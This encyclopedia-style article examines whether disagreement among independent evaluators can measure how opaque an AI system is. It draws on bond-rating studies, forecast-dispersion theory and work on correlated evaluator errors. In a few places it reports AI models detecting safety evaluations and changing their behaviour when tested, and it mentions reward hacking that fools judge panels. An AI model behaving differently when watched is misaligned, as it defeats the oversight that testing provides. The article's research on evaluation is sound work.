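# Disagreement among independent evaluators as a measure of AI system opacity

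## Opacity, evaluators and the proposal to measure one by the other

Disagreement among independent evaluators is a proposed measure of how opaque an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. If several competent outsiders study the same system and cannot agree about it, the system may be hard to see into, and the spread of their verdicts (their dispersion) might measure how hard. The approach has a track record in another field, but no published study appears to have computed such a measure for AI systems and then validated it.

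The method comes from banking because banks are a standard example of opacity: depositors, investors and regulators have to judge from outside how risky a bank's lending is. Rival agencies publish ratings of the same bank bonds, so Morgan (2000), in *Rating Banks*, could treat split ratings, where two agencies rate one bond differently, as a sign that a bank's risk is hard to judge.

### What opacity is

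Opacity here means how far a system's relevant properties stay unknown to competent outsiders who try to learn them. Philosophers use the word in much the same way, usually starting from Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition that a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know everything about it that matters for explaining its results. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, points out that on this definition a system is opaque only relative to a particular person, and its opacity consists in what that person does not know.

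Opacity also depends on access, meaning whether the evaluator may examine only the model's outputs or also its visible reasoning, its weights (the learned numbers inside it), its training data, or the company's internal documents. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a toy example. A worked solution to a maths problem has reasoning that is either valid or flawed, and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. A judge who reads only the final answer can sort them into ten groups, each containing one valid and one flawed solution. Longer grading instructions do not help. Five such judges will agree every time, as long as they can all read a digit, but none of them can tell whether the reasoning is sound. This is a problem for the proposal to measure opacity by disagreement, and it means that any figure for opacity must be reported with the question the evaluators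 were asked and the access they had.

### Where it comes from

In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) classifies opacity by who lacks the relevant knowledge. With "shallow" opacity, only the people affected lack it, as when a bank rejects a credit card application without giving reasons, though it could find them out. With "standard" or black-box opacity, the analysts and programmers lack it too. This is normal for neural networks, because their internal patterns come from training rather than from a programmer. With "deep" opacity, nobody could know, even with perfect expertise. Müller gives the example of a dataset. No expert can guarantee what it will reveal once someone combines it with other data or invents a new method of analysis. The argument also seems to apply to a released AI model, whose future behaviour depends on tools and instructions that nobody has written yet.

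In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) takes a governance perspective, distinguishing six forms of opacity and asking which would disappear if the people in charge disclosed more.

| Form | Where the opacity comes from | Rost's example | Does disclosure cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | A company withholds information that outsiders could understand | COMPAS, a US criminal sentencing tool | Yes |
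| Complexity | There is more material than the overseer can review | More than 1,250 authorised AI medical devices in the US | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal terms such as "fairness" into technical specifications | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Tests can show that a capability is present but not that it is absent | Plans for AI inspections on the nuclear model | No |
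| Adversarial | The system behaves differently when under test | Model testing by the UK AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | The developer writes, runs and interprets its own checks | AI companies' voluntary safety commitments | No |

One analyst drew these categories from six cases, and Rost offers them as hypotheses. Even so, the adversarial row raises a concern about any disagreement index. Rost cites evidence that leading models detect safety evaluations with about 80 percent accuracy and adjust their outputs (other researchers call this evaluation awareness). Four testing teams could therefore agree perfectly about behaviour that occurs only during tests.

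One kind of opacity, secrecy, is already measured. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The mean was 41, down 17 points in a year. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the mean as 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest score, 14. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, although both let anyone download their models' weights. Because a checklist like this can measure secrecy, the case for a disagreement index has to rest on the other kinds of opacity, where the developer has nothing to disclose because it does not know either.

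### Risk, complexity and vague questions

A roulette wheel is risky but transparent, since anyone can work out the odds. Morgan likewise distinguishes risk from opacity in banks, and places opacity closer to what the economist Frank Knight called uncertainty than to risk, a term Knight reserved for hazards with known odds.

An opaque system can also be dependable. In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) examine how astronomers make pictures of black holes from sparse, noisy radio data that very many different pictures could fit. They argue that astronomers can rely on a machine-learning program that nobody understands, provided that other methods independently check its results, much as scientists can come to trust an instrument by its performance without knowing how it works. A high or low score on a disagreement index would therefore be a poor reason to call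 a system dangerous or safe.

Complexity is better thought of as one cause of opacity. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, trace three ways it makes the training of a neural network hard to understand. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large differences later, each update feeds back into the next, and training is sensitive to the data. Designers see every step and still struggle to explain what happens, so more access would not solve the problem. But a simple system can also be opaque. COMPAS is a plain statistical model for predicting reoffending, but outsiders could not check its method because it was a trade secret. In a study that Rost cites, its predictions were about as good as those of untrained volunteers. Between these cases, Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in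 the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe systems that an expert could understand in principle but never does in practice, because the model has too many parts or because a new version replaces it before the review is finished.

Vagueness in the question is the most misleading of the three, because it produces the same disagreement that the index would measure. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) had three language models judge 5,000 answers against OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. One judge flagged 48.1 percent of the answers as problematic and the other two flagged about 36 percent. Every judge had the full text, so nothing about the answers was hidden. They disagreed at least partly because the rules were ambiguous. For example, it was unclear whether an answer breaks the rule on factual accuracy if everything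 in it is true but it leaves things out. An index that didn't account for this ambiguity would count the disagreement as opacity in the model.

### Who the evaluators are

An evaluator is any person, team, institution or program that gives a verdict on an AI system or its outputs. Four groups produce enough verdicts to be worth considering.

Judges of outputs grade single answers or single runs of a task. Some are people, but many are now LLM judges, language models that grade the work of other AI systems. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), for example, four automatic evaluators scored the same 2,160 recorded episodes of AI agents at work. Each verdict is about whether the agent did the task properly in one episode, so judging the system requires combining many verdicts.

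Auditors examine the AI system itself, ideally with access to more than its outputs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification from evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training. Evaluation measures or describes properties of a model or of the company that runs it. They reserve the term "frontier AI audit" for outside work that does both with deep access to non-public information. Researchers who compare auditing techniques often ask a narrower question, such as whether a model has a particular hidden behaviour.

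Government institutes, non-profits and rating projects assess AI systems that companies have released or are about to release, and publish a grade or report on the system or its developer. They are AI's closest equivalent to credit rating agencies.

Forecasters estimate when AI will reach some level of ability or how likely it is to cause a certain harm. Economists were using disagreement among forecasters to gauge uncertainty about the economy before Morgan applied the idea to bond raters. A great advantage of forecasts over the other verdicts is that many of them eventually turn out right or wrong.

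These groups judge different things, so their disagreements do not measure a single quantity. For example, judges may agree on every transcript a model produces while forecasters disagree sharply about what its successor will do.

### Four simple measures

The split share is the proportion of cases in which two evaluators give different verdicts. The mean absolute gap is the average distance between their verdicts. Suppose two institutes grade four systems from 1 to 5, and the pairs of grades are 2 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 4, and 5 and 5. They differ on two of the four systems, so the split share is 50 percent, and the mean absolute gap is (0 + 1 + 3 + 0) / 4 = 1 grade.

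With more than two evaluators, the natural measure of disagreement is the variance, which is the sum of the squared distances between each verdict and the average, divided by the number of evaluators minus one. If three forecasters put the chance of an event at 10, 30 and 50 percent, their average is 30 and the squared distances are 400, 0 and 400. The variance is therefore 400, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 20 percentage points. Squaring gives an evaluator far from the average a lot of influence, which the user of the index may not want.

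Kappa corrects for luck. Two evaluators who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither of them is paying attention, so kappa asks how much of the possible agreement beyond chance they achieved:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two auditors each examine the same 100 systems, and each passes 50 and fails 50. They both pass 40, both fail another 40, and disagree on the remaining 20, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Two auditors who each passed half the systems at random would agree with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

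If both auditors are instead lenient and each passes 90 systems, they could both pass 80, split on 20, and never fail the same one. Observed agreement is still 0.80, but chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa drops to about −0.11. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* identifies this sensitivity to how common each category is as the major concern about kappa, and *Measuring agreement among several raters* describes how high agreement can occur with a low or even negative kappa. The problem would be severe in AI safety testing if serious failures were rare. Anyone who compares kappas between two systems should also look at the raw agreement and the failure rates.

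Kappa also needs many verdicts to estimate chance agreement, so it can measure disagreement across a class of systems or across many outputs of one system. Unlike the gap and the variance, it cannot measure disagreement over a single overall grade for one model.

### What has to be true for the inference to work

Disagreement indicates opacity only if the evaluators answer the same question, use comparable scales, form their views independently and each have some private information. Current AI evaluation makes each of these conditions hard to meet.

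For their disagreement to measure opacity, evaluators need to be answering the same question. *PrivacyEvalClaw* (2026) examined why automatic evaluators disagree about whether an AI answer leaks private information, and found two recurring reasons. Some evaluators lacked a necessary skill, such as reading encoded text that an ordinary decoder could unscramble. Others defined a leak differently, with some requiring explicit disclosure and others also counting advice on where to find the information. Neither reason makes the system opaque to a competent outsider. Evaluators also need to be testing the same version. *Update Opacity* (2026) deals with systems that keep their name while an update changes their answers to the same input. Two teams that test such a system a month apart may disagree and both be right.

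Scales matter because evaluators differ in strictness, meaning that some consistently grade more harshly than others. If one institute always grades one notch below another, the split share is 100 percent and the mean gap is one notch, yet both institutes may be certain about every system.

A lack of independence among evaluators has the opposite effect and makes opaque things look clear. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 items about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models tended to go wrong on the same items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine carried as much information as about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected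 to all be wrong on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) put a different panel of ten at about 3.5 independent judges. The models in these panels did not need to confer or copy one another to make the same errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that all the members of a committee may respond to the same misleading feature, in which case disagreement among them cannot expose the error.

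The least obvious condition is that each evaluator has private information. If five institutes read the same company report and test the same public chatbot in the same way, they will tend to reach the same verdict, however little the report contains. For their verdicts to differ, each needs information the others lack, even if that is only the results of its own experiments. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI rest on public information and public products, so evaluators may agree simply because they share the same evidence. Unequal access is also a problem. When one auditor has seen the weights and another has only used the chatbot, their disagreement may reflect the difference in access more than the model. Developers usually grant deeper access through what Brundage and colleagues describe as bespoke contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, so a reader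 of two conflicting reports often can't tell whether access or the model explains the disagreement.

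## What theory says disagreement can and cannot reveal

Accounting researchers long used the spread of financial analysts' earnings forecasts as a proxy for the analysts' uncertainty. *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment* (Barron, Kim and colleagues, 1998) derives what the spread measures. Its model applies almost unchanged to AI evaluators, and it reveals two problems with a simple disagreement index. The spread captures only part of the evaluators' uncertainty, and it can be small either because they know a lot or because they know almost nothing.

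### Shared and private information

Suppose N evaluators each estimate the same number, such as the score a new AI model would get on a test nobody has run yet. All of them have read the developer's report, which suggests a best guess. The precision of this common information, h, is 1 divided by the variance of the guess's error. Each evaluator also runs private experiments, which give a reading of the true score with precision s. All the errors are normally distributed and independent.

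A rational evaluator combines the two sources, giving more weight to whichever is more precise:

verdict = (h × common guess + s × private reading) / (h + s)

The error in the verdict is then a weighted sum of two errors. The error in the common guess has variance 1/h and gets the weight h/(h + s), so it contributes (h/(h + s))² × 1/h, which simplifies to h/(h + s)². Everyone read the same report, so this part is identical for all the evaluators. It is the shared error, C. By the same steps, the private error contributes s/(h + s)². This part differs from one evaluator to the next and makes their verdicts differ, so it equals the dispersion, D, meaning the variance one would expect among the verdicts. Adding the two gives the total uncertainty, V, which is the expected squared error of a single evaluator:

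V = C + D = h/(h + s)² + s/(h + s)² = 1/(h + s)

V is the closest thing in the model to opacity, but only D can be observed from the verdicts. A misleading report from the developer shifts every verdict by the same amount, so their spread doesn't change.

V = C + D also holds when some evaluators have better private information than others. V is then the average of their individual uncertainties, and C is the average covariance between two evaluators' errors.

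To learn C, someone has to wait for the true answer and compare it with the verdicts. Averaging N verdicts leaves the shared error untouched and divides the private part by N, so the expected squared error of the average verdict, SE, is:

SE = C + D/N

Substituting this into V = C + D gives a formula that uses only things a researcher can observe:

V = (1 − 1/N)D + SE

The same two observations also yield the quality of each kind of information, since s = D/V² and h = (SE − D/N)/V².

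### The same disagreement from good and bad evidence

The table shows what happens to five evaluators as their private experiments improve while the common information stays at h = 1.

| Private precision (s) | Dispersion (D) | Shared error (C) | Total uncertainty (V) | Squared error of the average verdict (SE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/9 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.828 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
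| 9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0021 |

When evaluators have no private information (s = 0), they agree perfectly but are as uncertain as the model allows. As their experiments improve, the evaluators start to rely on the results, and their verdicts spread out. Dispersion peaks when private and common information are equally precise (s = h). Beyond that point, further improvement makes the verdicts converge on the truth.

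Dispersion is 0.09 with both the poor experiments (s = 1/9) and the good ones (s = 9), but total uncertainty is 0.9 with the poor experiments and 0.1 with the good ones. Someone who saw only the five verdicts could not tell which panel had produced them. The error of the average verdict differs widely between the panels, at 0.828 with the poor experiments and 0.028 with the good ones, but computing it requires outcomes as well as verdicts.

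If a developer gave every auditor enough access to run better private tests, moving s from 1/9 to 1, disagreement would nearly triple while uncertainty fell by almost half. The system would then appear more opaque on an index based on disagreement alone. Improving the public report would not cause this problem, because for any given s above zero, disagreement falls steadily as h rises.

Real forecasters can be on either side of the peak, which occurs when private information makes up 50 percent of their total precision. Barron and colleagues cite a 1998 working paper by Byard, which used their formulas to estimate that this share was 20 percent for analysts a year before an earnings announcement and 56 percent just before it.

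Knowing how experienced the evaluators are can sometimes substitute for knowing the outcome. *Forecast Dispersion and the Price Impact of Macroeconomic News* (Badidi, 2026) finds the same hump in a model with experienced and inexperienced forecasters. If w is the average weight they put on common information, dispersion is w(1 − w)/h. With h = 1, a dispersion of 0.09 fits both w = 0.9 and w = 0.1. Investors in the model can tell which value is correct because they know from earlier announcements how many of the forecasters are experienced. For this to work with AI evaluators, they would need a track record, which requires knowing past outcomes.

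The original model also makes demanding assumptions. It requires that any information shared by two evaluators be shared by all of them, but two AI institutes might use a test suite that a third has never seen. It also requires verdicts to be honest best estimates. Barron and colleagues note that analysts tend towards optimism, which inflates the error, and an optimism common to all of them would not affect the dispersion. They call the effect of herding, where analysts move towards one another's forecasts, an open issue. Finally, D and SE are long-run averages, so estimating them requires pooling many cases. Here, that would mean pooling many AI models and assuming that evaluators were about equally well informed on all of them.

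### Why the verdicts alone are not enough

The error that judges share cannot be recovered from their scores alone. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* gives a short proof. If the true quality of each answer changes by some amount and every judge's error changes by the opposite amount, the scores stay the same. For example, if five judges give an answer 6, 7, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, the answer might deserve a 7, or it might deserve a 3 with every judge's error four points higher. An analyst needs either an outside check or extra assumptions to tell which explanation is right.

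The outside check has to be accurate. The same paper shows that when a stronger judge stands in for the truth, its random errors look exactly like errors shared by the whole panel. The estimate of C is then too high by the variance of those errors, and the panel's disagreement does not reveal the problem. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) offers a way to separate the two kinds of error, but the method needs at least two outside checks. It also assumes that a single common factor explains all the errors the judges share. The paper calls this assumption untestable, and it is likely to fail for LLM judges built on the same underlying model.

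Yes-or-no verdicts have the same difficulty. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two evaluators who wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, with a correlation of ρ between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If one evaluator accepts 10 percent of false claims and another accepts 5 percent, both accept the same 0.5 percent when their errors are independent. If the better evaluator makes only mistakes that the other also makes, both accept the same 5 percent. They disagree on 14 percent of false claims in the first case and 5 percent in the second. Two evaluators of fixed accuracy can therefore disagree nearly three times as often when their mistakes overlap less, which is also when a second evaluator helps more.

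Gorbett and colleagues found one kind of shared error that can be detected without an answer key. They asked models about a claim and its opposite separately. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72, and both also accept that it is smaller, they must share at least one mistake. The team tested 15 open-weight language models and found that up to 37 percent of the claims two models both accepted were false. Contradictions alone showed that at least 11 percent were false. This is only a minimum, because a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one never contradicts itself. The method therefore detects the fewest shared errors among evaluators that are consistently wrong.

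### How much disagreement misses in practice

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, measured the shared part of the models' error directly by comparing their answers with real survey results. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as if they were people from each of 12 countries. Of the variance in their errors, 58 percent was common to all six models, and their disagreement would not have revealed it.

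Disagreement was a better sign of invalid estimates in comparisons between countries. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was off by more than ten percentage points, then checked how often an invalid estimate had more disagreement behind it than a valid one. This happened 71 percent of the time for the share of people in one country who chose an answer, and 87 percent of the time for the difference between two countries. Comparisons did better because 65 percent of the shared error was the same in every country, so it cancelled out when Zerhoudi subtracted one country's share from another's.

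This suggests that a disagreement index could be more useful for comparing two AI systems than for giving one system an absolute score, provided the same panel judges both and its shared mistake is the same for each. The comparison would fail if the mistake applied to only one system, for example if one behaved well only when it recognised a test and the other behaved the same everywhere. Even in Zerhoudi's data, about a fifth of the original error variance was shared by the models but differed by country, so the subtraction did not remove it and disagreement among the models did not reveal it.

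Adding evaluators doesn't remove the biases they share, and it can make a panel look more reliable than it is. In an example from *Decision System Engineering* (2026), averaging twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 cuts random noise to 29% of a single evaluator's but leaves almost all of the bias.

A larger panel can make disagreement less useful. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, studied groups of simulated classifiers, programs that sort cases into two categories. As a group grows, the spread among its members becomes a better guide to whether a case is of the unusual kind that makes them scatter. But the extra information the spread gives about whether their joint verdict is wrong shrinks at least as fast as 1/N. This follows the logic of SE = C + D/N. In a large panel the private errors nearly cancel, so the average verdict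 is wrong mostly because of errors the members share, and the spread contains no information about those.

In their simulations, a reviewer could check only 10 percent of cases. Choosing the cases with the most disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than choosing those where the average verdict was closest to undecided. When the unusual cases scattered the classifiers' verdicts most, the shortfall grew from 13 points with three classifiers to 57 points with fifty. These results come from simulated classifiers under simplified statistical conditions, but any proposed index should still have to outperform the average verdict. If the average verdict already identifies the doubtful cases, measuring disagreement may add little.

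### Cautious raters and lopsided splits

The discussion so far has considered how much evaluators disagree, but not which of them is harsher. Morgan noticed that when bond rating agencies disagreed, the same agency was usually harsher, and built a model in which opacity makes disagreement more one-sided.

Each agency in the model estimates a bond's chance of default and gives it an A if the estimate is below some cutoff and a B if it is above. An A-rated bond that defaults was overrated, and a B-rated bond that doesn't default was underrated. Agencies want to avoid both mistakes, because investors complain about overrating and issuers complain about underrating. A neutral agency minds both equally, but a cautious one minds overrating more, so it sets a lower cutoff and gives fewer As. When a sector becomes harder to judge, both mistakes become more likely. The neutral agency has no reason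 to move its cutoff, but the cautious agency lowers its own further. More bonds then fall between the two cutoffs, and these get an A from the neutral agency and a B from the cautious one.

A made-up example from AI testing illustrates the effect. Suppose half of all systems have a serious flaw, and two institutes each run their own test. The neutral institute passes a system if the chance of a flaw is below 50 percent. The cautious institute thinks a wrong pass is four times as bad as a wrong fail, so it passes a system only if that chance is below 20 percent.

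If the tests are right 95 percent of the time, a clean result leaves a 5 percent chance of a flaw, which is low enough for both institutes to pass the system. They disagree only when their tests give different results, which happens for 9.5 percent of systems, and each institute is harsher in half of those cases. If the systems are so opaque that the tests are right only 70 percent of the time, a clean result leaves a 30 percent chance of a flaw. The neutral institute still passes a system with a clean result, but the cautious institute fails every system. They disagree on 50 percent of systems, and the cautious institute is harsher every time.

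Morgan's prediction depends on the raters differing in caution. If both institutes in the example were cautious, they would fail all the opaque systems, and their disagreement would fall to zero even though their tests had become much less informative.

The result also assumes that there are only two grades, that both agencies draw their estimates from the same distribution, that greater opacity widens that distribution without moving its average, and that each agency weighs the two mistakes the same way in every sector. The last assumption is doubtful for AI. An institute may be far more cautious about help with biological weapons than about rude answers. Its verdicts on weapons would then be lopsided because the stakes were higher, even if the system were no harder to understand.

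The mathematics in Morgan's 2000 version also has a flaw. The agency there minimises a weighted sum of the default rate among A bonds and the non-default rate among B bonds. If it weights the two equally, Morgan's condition puts its cutoff in the middle of the distribution. But if the estimates follow a bell curve, a cutoff in the middle gives a higher sum than any other cutoff nearby. It leaves the average A and B bonds about 1.6 standard deviations apart, while a cutoff one standard deviation to either side separates them by about 1.8 and so sorts them better by this measure. The argument about caution still holds, as the testing example shows, but the proof is best read as an illustration of it.

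When building an index, an analyst can safely subtract a constant difference in strictness between two institutes. But if the gap widens for certain kinds of system, the widening may be a sign of opacity, and a correction that removed it would discard the evidence Morgan was looking for.

### When disagreement equals error

The result most favourable to this idea comes from machine learning. In *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to classify images, using the same design but different random choices during training. They found that the share of new images on which two networks disagreed was close to the share that a single network got wrong. In one experiment with small photographs in ten categories, networks trained on separate data made errors on 33.6 percent of images and disagreed on 34.8 percent.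 Networks trained on the same data in a different order made errors on 33.5 percent and disagreed on 30.2 percent. This looked like a way to estimate a system's error rate without knowing the correct answers, since measuring disagreement doesn't require them.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average, if the networks are calibrated as a group. This means, for example, that of the images that 80 percent of all the networks one could train this way call a cat, 80 percent are cats. The proof for two categories takes a few lines and starts with all the images for which a fraction q of networks vote "cat".

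- Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one says cat and the other doesn't, which has probability q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).
- By calibration, a fraction q of these images are cats, and a random network gets those wrong with probability 1 − q. The other 1 − q are not cats, and it gets those wrong with probability q. The error rate is therefore also 2q(1 − q).

For q = 0.8, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 32 percent. The two rates are equal for every value of q, so they are equal across the whole collection of images. If the group is badly calibrated, this equality no longer holds. Suppose 80 percent of networks say cat but only 60 percent of the images are cats. Disagreement is still 32 percent, but the error rate is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44 percent. Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between the two rates cannot exceed a particular measure of the group's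 calibration error.

*It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) derives the theorem from bias and variance, which connects it to V = C + D. If each verdict is scored by its squared error, the disagreement rate equals the variance among the verdicts (D), and the error rate equals half the total (V/2). So when disagreement equals error, D is half of V and C is the other half. The theorem holds because calibration makes the part of the error that disagreement doesn't reveal (C) equal to the part it does (D).

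Later work found that the condition tends to fail where the theorem would be most useful. In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) trained 25 networks and tested them on familiar images and on a collection that included unfamiliar ones. On both sets, calibration got worse as disagreement rose, and it was worse overall on the unfamiliar images. They also pointed out a circularity, since checking whether a group is calibrated on new data requires the correct answers, and anyone who has those can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues accept this limit in their own paper.

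Disagreement can still rank systems when it can't give their exact error rates. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested how well agreement between models predicts their accuracy on unfamiliar images. Calibration broke down on two collections of these images, yet the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance was 0.926 on one and 0.979 on the other, where calibration was worse. Kirsch and Gal also found that errors rose almost linearly with disagreement. The pattern seems to hold more widely than the theorem meant to explain it, although all of this evidence comes from image classification tasks with a clear right answer.

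There is much less reason to expect panels of people, institutes or unrelated language models to meet the condition. The theorem concerns random draws from a single training procedure, which Jiang and colleagues could run a hundred times to observe the whole group. Government AI institutes can't be reproduced that way. Different language models are not random draws from one procedure either, and they share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on HELM, a collection of standard tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

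Even when each evaluator is honest and well calibrated, the dispersion of their verdicts may not match their shared error. Every evaluator in the model of Barron and colleagues is rational, yet the shared error C equals the dispersion D in only one row of the table above, where private and common information are equally precise. C is a ninth of D when s = 9 and nine times D when s = 1/9. The panel as a whole is calibrated only if the truth behaves like one more verdict from the same panel. If the evaluators know a great deal, their verdicts will surround the truth more closely than that, and if they rely on the same weak report, they will all be further from it.

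Image classifiers make thousands of predictions that people can later check, but an institute that publishes a few verdicts a year on whether AI models could help someone build a weapon may never see enough outcomes to tell whether its panel is calibrated.

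## Studies of banks and firms whose bonds received split ratings

Bond rating agencies publish thousands of ratings on matching scales, so they offer a much better test of whether disagreement measures opacity than a handful of AI institutes could. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) rate most of the bonds that US companies sell to the public. Morgan used their disagreements to test a belief behind much bank regulation, that banks are more opaque than other companies. The only earlier study Morgan knew of had looked at stock trading and mostly found no difference between the two.

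Morgan published the study as a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report in April 2000 and as an article in the *American Economic Review* in 2002, with the same main conclusions in both. The figures below come from the staff report.

### Banks compared with other industries

Morgan's sample is 7,862 bonds that US companies issued between January 1983 and July 1993. Morgan turned each grade into a number from 1 (best) to 16 (worst), where each step is one "notch". The study uses only the first grade each agency gave a bond, because the two agencies don't revise their ratings on the same day and later grades would have added false splits.

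| Issuer | Bonds | Average rating | Split ratings | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 150 | 6.2 | 81.3% | 0.09 |
| Mining | 107 | 10.9 | 71.0% | 0.23 |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 511 | 10.1 | 63.6% | 0.30 |
| Banks | 848 | 5.3 | 62.9% | 0.30 |
| Manufacturing | 1,858 | 8.5 | 56.3% | 0.39 |
| Public utilities | 1,884 | 6.9 | 50.1% | 0.45 |
| Other finance and real estate | 1,941 | 4.2 | 34.8% | 0.57 |
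| All non-banks | 7,014 | 7.1 | 50.0% | 0.45 |

Banks are not that unusual on these raw figures, since shops have the same kappa and mining companies have a lower one. But the bonds of shops and mining companies were much riskier, and the agencies disagree more about risky bonds. In Morgan's data, each extra notch of risk added 2.4 percentage points to the chance of a split.

Morgan used a regression to compare bonds with the same average rating, maturity, size and year of issue. With these controls, the gap in split frequency between banks and non-banks grew from nearly 13 percentage points to about 18. It grew because bank bonds, on average, were rated almost two notches safer than other bonds and matured five years sooner, and both traits usually go with fewer splits.

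Only insurers had more splits than banks, by about 20 points. Manufacturers had about 13 points fewer. The "other finance" group had 26 points fewer, which Morgan plausibly attributes to most of its bonds being backed by a fixed pool of assets, held in a separate legal entity where managers could not swap them for something riskier. Mining was within two points of banking, a difference that was not statistically significant. This similarity may support the measure, since Morgan cites research in which oil and gas companies warn investors that their projects are hard to assess.

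The regression is much better at comparing sectors than at predicting what happens to a given bond. Its fit was 0.05, on a measure where 1 would be perfect prediction.

The splits over banks were also lopsided, as Morgan's model of cautious raters predicts. Moody's was the harsher agency in 68 percent of the splits over banks and 83 percent of those over insurers, compared with about half of the splits over non-banks as a whole. Manufacturers fit the model less well, because S&P was the harsher agency in 56 percent of the splits over them. If Moody's were simply more cautious, it should have been harsher on manufacturers too.

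### Disagreement about banks or about bailouts

Before 1987, the agencies split over banks about as often as over other companies, or slightly less. After that, splits over banks became more and more common while splits over most other companies declined. By 1993, splits over banks had become as common as splits over insurers.

Government policy toward failing banks had changed shortly before 1987, and it seems unlikely that bank lending itself suddenly became harder to assess that year. After the rescue of Continental Illinois in 1984, the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, told Congress that the largest US banks were too big to fail. Then in July 1986 the First National Bank of Oklahoma City failed, and regulators arranged a sale that protected the bank's creditors but not those of its parent holding company, which defaulted on its bonds. Since holding companies issue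 most bank bonds, investors could no longer count on a rescue.

This could have increased disagreement in two ways. The agencies may have found it difficult to judge the banks on their own merits, as they now had to. Or they may have viewed the banks similarly but disagreed about whether the government would let a large one fail. In that case the splits would measure uncertainty about regulators, and the banks themselves might be transparent. Both explanations predict that the rise would be steepest for the banks once considered too big to fail, as it was, so this pattern doesn't show which is right.

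Morgan reasoned that if the agencies disagreed about the banks themselves, they should disagree more about banks with assets that outsiders find hard to value or keep track of. To test this, Morgan matched 532 bonds from 96 bank holding companies to the companies' balance sheets, usually from the quarter before each bond was issued, and examined how the gap between the two ratings varied with the banks' mix of assets.

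Disagreement rose when a bank held more loans in place of securities, and rose more than twice as steeply with trading assets. Loans are hard to value because outsiders know little about the borrowers. Trading assets usually have a clear price, but a bank can change its positions faster than outsiders can follow. Disagreement fell when banks had more of their assets in premises, which are fixed in place, and when they had more capital, the owners' funds that absorb losses before creditors suffer. Cash also increased disagreement, which Morgan had not predicted. The explanation, offered after the result, is that managers can easily spend cash or move it elsewhere.

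These comparisons control for the year of issue, so a general loss of faith in bailouts could not have produced their results, but differences in bailout prospects between banks could have. About a dozen large banks do most of the trading, and a government is most likely to rescue those banks. Morgan therefore compared each bank with itself at different dates, which removes the effect of the bank's permanent traits. The rating agencies still disagreed more when a bank had more loans and trading assets, and less when it had more capital. The effect of premises reversed, perhaps because banks that add buildings are often absorbing another bank.

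Another result fits both interpretations. When Morgan divided the bonds in half by the issuer's capital, loans and trading assets increased disagreement only in the half with less capital. Morgan concludes that capital reassures outsiders about assets they can't see. But a bailout matters only to the creditors of a bank that might fail, so disagreement about bailouts should also be concentrated among banks with little capital. The asset test makes it hard to believe that the agencies disagreed only about bailouts, but it doesn't show how much of the increase after 1986 came from each cause.

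### Random errors on borderline bonds

In 1986 Louis Ederington proposed a simpler explanation for split ratings. He found that Moody's and S&P gave similar weight to the usual signs of risk, such as a company's size and debt, and he found no systematic difference in their standards. Since rating also involves judgement, each agency makes some random errors. If a bond's true risk is close to the line between two grades, a small error can lead the agencies to give it different grades. A split would then mean only that the bond was a borderline case.

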